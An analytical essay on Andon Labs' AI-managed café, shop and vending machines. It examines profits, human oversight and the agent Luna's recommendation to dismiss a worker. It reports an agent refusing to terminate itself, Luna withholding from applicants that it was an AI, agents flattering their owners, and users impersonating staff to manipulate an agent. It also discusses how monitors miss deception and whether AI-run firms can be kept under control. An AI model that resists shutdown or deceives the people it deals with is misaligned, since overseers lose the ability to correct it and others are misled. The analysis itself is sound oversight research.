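Andon Labs reported sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor in the first two weeks. PBS later reported total sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. These figures don't clearly show whether the café is succeeding or failing, because much of the money went on one-off setup costs and some of the sales were unusual. The Express Tribune (2026) reported 50 to 80 curious customers a day in the first week, and one of those it quoted was an AI researcher. The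 company also reported two purchases that an ordinary new café could not count on: one customer prepaid 9,000 kronor for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months.

Petersson gives more weight to the labour inspection, which he described to Fortune. Passing it was an achievement, but the inspectors were assessing a workplace backed by a human-run company. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told reporters that Mona had set a good salary, and that if it hadn't, "we would have stepped in". Baristas working for an autonomous organization without such a company would lack that protection.

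It is hard to learn much about AI management from one café, and Lukas Petersson partly agrees. He told Latent Space that two sites, the café and the San Francisco shop, were too few to show statistically which models make a profit, but that the agents' behaviour was still informative. That behaviour shows what can happen, but not whether an AI manager wastes more food than a human one. New café owners also buy too many tomatoes, so the company would need to compare its café with a similar one run by a human, which it doesn't have.

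The length of real deployments should be a strength, but it also makes changes in performance hard to explain. Andon Labs first ran the machine in Anthropic's office on an old Claude Sonnet model and had switched it to the latest one by the time of the Latent Space interview. If the machine does better now, the cause could be the new model, the extra shelves or the second agent that the company added as chief executive. Keeping the old model would solve this, but the results would then describe a system that few people still used. Anthropic released at least four major models between February and June 2026. Unlike a real café, a simulation can cover a year of trading before the next release.

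Customers at the vending machines also distorted the results. Andon Labs counts their daily attempts to trick its agents as free safety testing, but admits that these attempts may "sacrifice some realism". They are useful for finding out whether an agent can be fooled, but not for estimating how often it would be fooled in a hospital canteen.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from the company running the experiment. Backlund acknowledged that the team probably misses things in the agents' enormous logs. Searching the logs for material to tweet about also favours funny and alarming incidents over typical ones. Petersson described a subtler pressure from the laboratories that pay for the tests. He told The Cognitive Revolution that xAI had invited Andon Labs on stage at the launch of its new model, Grok 4, after it came top of Vending-Bench. xAI would probably not have done so if Grok had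 come fourth, he said, and he didn't know what that does to "our subconsciousness". He hopes Vending-Bench will become so standard that a laboratory would look bad for leaving out its score. That would make it harder for a laboratory to hide a poor result, but outsiders would still be unable to check how Andon Labs reads its own logs.

### People who never agreed to take part

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, objects to the café for a different reason. The baristas knew they were working for an AI, but the suppliers and the police had not agreed to join an experiment and had to spend time dealing with the AI's mistakes. Willison doesn't think it is ethical to run trials that "steal time from people". He compares the café with AI Village, another experiment with agents, which infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you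 emails. Willison thinks Mona's conduct was much worse than an unwanted email. He proposes that the operators approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

People also fill in forms badly and change their orders. A supplier can charge for the trouble or drop the customer, but the police can't drop an applicant. A café owner might spend an evening drawing a bad plan, whereas an agent can produce one in seconds, so the only person who loses time is the official who has to read it. One café doing this is a small nuisance, but Andon Labs wants many more such businesses.

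Neither Petersson nor the company seems to have answered Willison directly. Hanna Petersson came closest when she told Nova News that the company wants to use the café to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before that becomes normal. That is a fairly good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't explain why suppliers should bear part of the burden without being asked.

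Willison's remedy would also limit the research less than one might expect. In 2025 a customer claiming to have a million dollars asked one of the vending agents to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted a sales enquiry to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A human reviewer stopped the email, but Andon Labs still learned what the agent had tried to do, and published the draft. The review did prevent anyone from finding out how the university would have answered or what the agent would have done next. But when the podcast's host asked that August where a human check would be most useful, Backlund first answered "sending an email".

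## What part human oversight plays

Andon Labs' Y Combinator profile reads "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet in its August 2025 safety report, the company promised to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and safeguards can resist manipulation. A year later, people still reviewed and carried out the agent Luna's recommendation to dismiss a shop worker.

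The promise came after some users persuaded an agent in the vending business to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agents could see only people's display names on Slack, the office chat service, so the users made profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's. According to Andon Labs, no order went out because a person still had to approve the purchase.

The slogan and the promise are compatible if the company means the slogan as a long-term goal and the promise as its practice until then. But the report gives no test for when the safeguards are good enough, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to dropping the approvals.

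It is also unclear why safety from human approval should be a mirage. People might be bad at checking, or they might check well but cost too much to keep. Petersson's public statements mostly support the second explanation. He expects firms with no human decision-makers to undercut firms that have them, so a safeguard that needs people would last only as long as companies were willing to pay for it. The safety report adds that people can't review everything the agents write and do, even with only seven machines. Neither point shows that people check badly, and the MacBook order is evidence that they can check well.

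Human review may cost less than Petersson's forecast suggests, at least for a shop. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, puts the agent's workload at dozens of decisions a day. If it makes 40, and a person needs two minutes to check each one, review would take 80 minutes a day. One reviewer could then cover six shops in an eight-hour shift, which is much cheaper than employing six managers. Delay is a greater problem, because an agent that works at night would have to wait until morning for an answer. The reviewer would also see 240 requests a day and might start approving them without reading. Cost is a stronger argument against review for an online business whose agent takes thousands of actions a day.

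### Approving, watching and stopping

The slogan rejects only the approval of each action, so people could still monitor an agent and step in to correct or stop it.

Andon Labs monitors its agents with both people and models. In 2025 its staff could still review almost all customer conversations. Other language models monitored the agents as they worked, and another searched the records afterwards for misbehavior that develops more slowly. The company admits that the live monitors get too little context to determine whether an agent is telling the truth, and that a more capable model could keep its real motives out of the reasoning it shows.

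The company also keeps the power to intervene. Petersson said it would overrule Luna if the agent made an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The organization Andon Labs wants to build would therefore give up approvals but could keep monitoring and intervention, with models doing more of the monitoring. That aim is easier to defend than the slogan suggests, but it makes good monitoring essential, because a mistake has to be noticed before anyone can stop it.

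### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, is the company's fullest trial of this arrangement. People signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. The agent, Luna, received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The rent is nearly three times Luna's budget, so people made the largest commitment in the business.

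Luna decided almost everything else, including the name, stock, prices and opening hours. The post written in its voice says no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals to sell artists' work or its changes to staff schedules. Luna turned to "the Board" when a tool broke, when it lacked an ability or when it was unsure about strategy. This saves people a lot of time, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help, and Luna did not recognise several of its mistakes.

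It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, for example, and put the 999 left over on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking for someone to come in. Petersson called this ironic, since the shop most needed to be prepared that day. It also approved seven working days in a row, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. California law can require extra pay for that, which Andon Labs would owe.

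A person checking orders and rotas would probably have caught these mistakes. But having a person in the shop is not enough if that person has no authority to act. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and The Next Web reports that the mugs arrived broken.

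Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone for five to 15 minutes, and offered some of them work after a single call. It did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The company disclosed this itself, and daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* lists it among the problems in the launch announcement. Applicants have an obvious interest in knowing who their boss will be, even if hiding it makes sense for an agent trying to fill vacancies. Once hired, the staff worked under security cameras that Luna used to run the shop, an arrangement Petersson has called "dystopian".

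Luna has not made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) gives the balance in mid-August as $61,186, down $38,814 in the five months since the start. Some of that money paid for fitting out the shop and for unsold stock, so the drop isn't all a trading loss.

These failures don't reduce the workers' pay, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees it. The company wrote in its launch announcement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and Fortune notes that it added "For now" after that sentence.

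### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. As far as Andon Labs knew, this was the first time an AI boss had done so. In the TIME article *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, Perrigo (2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of what having an AI boss could be like.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before the employee was hired. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook later disappeared from Luna's memory. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. At that rate, a worker reaches a third late arrival after about four shifts, so a warning would have been due around then if the lateness was unexcused.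 TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes problems besides lateness. Luna first approved and then forbade a trip to buy snacks on the company card, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because the shop would have nobody in charge if they left.

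Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the rule but recommended only a warning. TechFeed calls this a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal one. A staff member then told Luna that the employee had already received warnings. Luna reviewed the whole history, found the lateness, the misuse of the card and the ignored instructions, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with two weeks to improve.

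People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

Accounts of Luna's earlier conduct differ. The Star describes Luna routinely forgiving the lateness, while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes months of escalating warnings and extra training. Both could be true if Luna gave warnings and then forgot them, which would explain why someone had to remind it.

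Reports also differ on which model was used. The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, while The Star (20 August) and TechFeed named Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed models after the April opening, as it did with the machine in Anthropic's office. If so, one model may have written the handbook and another recommended the dismissal.

Human approval of each action would not have solved the lateness problem, because approval applies to things an agent tries to do, and Luna's main fault was doing nothing. This gives Andon Labs a better argument against relying on approvals than the cost of reviewers does. People are still needed, since Luna acted only after somebody who remembered the handbook stepped in. But a simple program that counted late arrivals could have reported the problem sooner than Luna or that person did, so some of this oversight doesn't need a person or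 a language model.

### The same case, seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the company gave no reason. According to TechFeed, more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that OpenAI's older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, Andon Labs tested it, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. GPT-4o was notorious for agreeing too readily with users, so the low figure fits the idea that this tendency also makes a model more lenient as a manager.

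Three runs per model is very few. If its runs are independent, a model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of doing so in all three. Three recommendations out of three therefore can't distinguish a model that always recommends dismissal from one that often doesn't. The overall pattern is more informative than any single model's result, but seven models are also too few to say much about how firmness changes with capability.

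A replay also tests only how a model judges a case that somebody has already noticed, so it can't show whether another model would have remembered the handbook for four months. The wording of the original prompt also matters, because asking whether an employee is "really the right fit" hints at the answer. Andon Labs' agents have often told people what they seemed to want to hear, and Luna may have done the same with its owners. Rerunning the case with a neutral question, and with one that favoured keeping the employee, would show how much of the recommendation came from the record.

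The search for a replacement is stronger evidence that the agents' judgment was weak. One candidate had changed jobs often and, by Barmann's account, had missed the first interview. Luna and the models in all 21 replays recommended hiring this person, treating the many jobs as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the trouble with the dismissed employee, they proposed checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

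Luna then failed to reach any of the references, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. In the replays, 17 of 21 runs made the same recommendation. Andon Labs finally made one confirmed reference a condition of the job, and the candidate wasn't hired. The models identified references as worth checking but mostly didn't treat the failed check as a reason to stop.

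### Managing people, with help

One can read this as evidence that agents can already manage people. Luna wrote a sensible attendance rule, gave clear instructions about the shop, and, once it had the full record, made a reasoned recommendation with a milder option, which is more than many human managers do. Most of the other models reached the same conclusion at least some of the time, so Luna's answer was not a fluke.

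The case is better evidence of how much people still contribute. They noticed the inaction, pointed Luna to its own rule, told it about the previous warnings, reviewed its recommendation and spoke to the employee. Afterwards they set the condition that prevented a doubtful hire. Luna wrote the rule and weighed the employee's record, which are real parts of management, but a manager also has to notice when a rule applies, and Luna did not do that unprompted. Andon Labs largely accepts this, writing that Luna "needed a nudge". It described the decision as a single event that had still changed its view of what current models would do.

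The leniency looks typical given the company's earlier findings. According to TechFeed, Luna and Mona, the agent in charge of the Stockholm café, had together approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals.

A lenient boss can be pleasant for the staff. A worker who had been at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make money. One contented worker is weak evidence about AI bosses, particularly when his pay comes from a research company that can afford to lose money on the shop.

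His easy job may also be temporary. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and he rejected the idea that the experiment had shown AI to be more ruthless. But he told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. These statements are consistent because the first is about Luna now and the second is about its successors. They imply that staff have so far benefited from a weakness in the models that developers have good commercial reasons to remove.

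Being legally employed by Andon Labs protects workers more reliably than the models' leniency does, but other companies don't have to copy this arrangement. A shop owner who uses an agent to save on management may not want to spend hours checking its decisions about staff. The owner would still be legally responsible, but could approve each dismissal after reading only the agent's summary. In Luna's case, that summary would at first have left out the previous warnings. A review protects workers only if the reviewer can check the facts independently and has time to do so.

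### Whether people can keep control

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of human-like AI, has argued that keeping AI-run companies under human control may be impossible. One reason to think so is that if a company that lets its agent act immediately can beat one that makes its agent wait, every owner has a reason to loosen the controls, even those who would prefer that everyone kept them. Another is that supervisors may stop understanding what they supervise. Someone who knows retail can judge an order for 1,000 toilet seat covers, but may not be able to judge a plan by an agent that understands the business far better. Owners could still stop the agent, but they would not know when to do so. They might also hesitate because closing a company hurts its workers and customers.

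Petersson's own forecast relies on much the same argument about competition, but he is more hopeful about what could replace human approval. He wants to use AI control to make these companies safe while they operate on their own. If that works, speed and safety will no longer conflict, and owners will have less reason to remove the safeguards.

Andon Market offers some support for his hope. A program could have caught the late arrivals, and another could block any job offer without a confirmed reference. But these are simple safeguards against forgetfulness and poor judgment. They are little evidence that people could control an agent that understands its safeguards and wants to avoid them, which is the harder problem. The company's monitors already struggled to tell whether much weaker agents were being truthful. Vendo's refusal to terminate itself also leaves some doubt about whether people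 could stop an agent.

Competition won't necessarily push companies to drop human oversight if governments set the same rules for everyone. For example, a law requiring a person to review every dismissal would apply to all employers in the country, so none could legally gain an advantage over a local rival by skipping the review. The law would offer less protection against foreign competitors, and it wouldn't help a reviewer who couldn't understand the agent's reasons.
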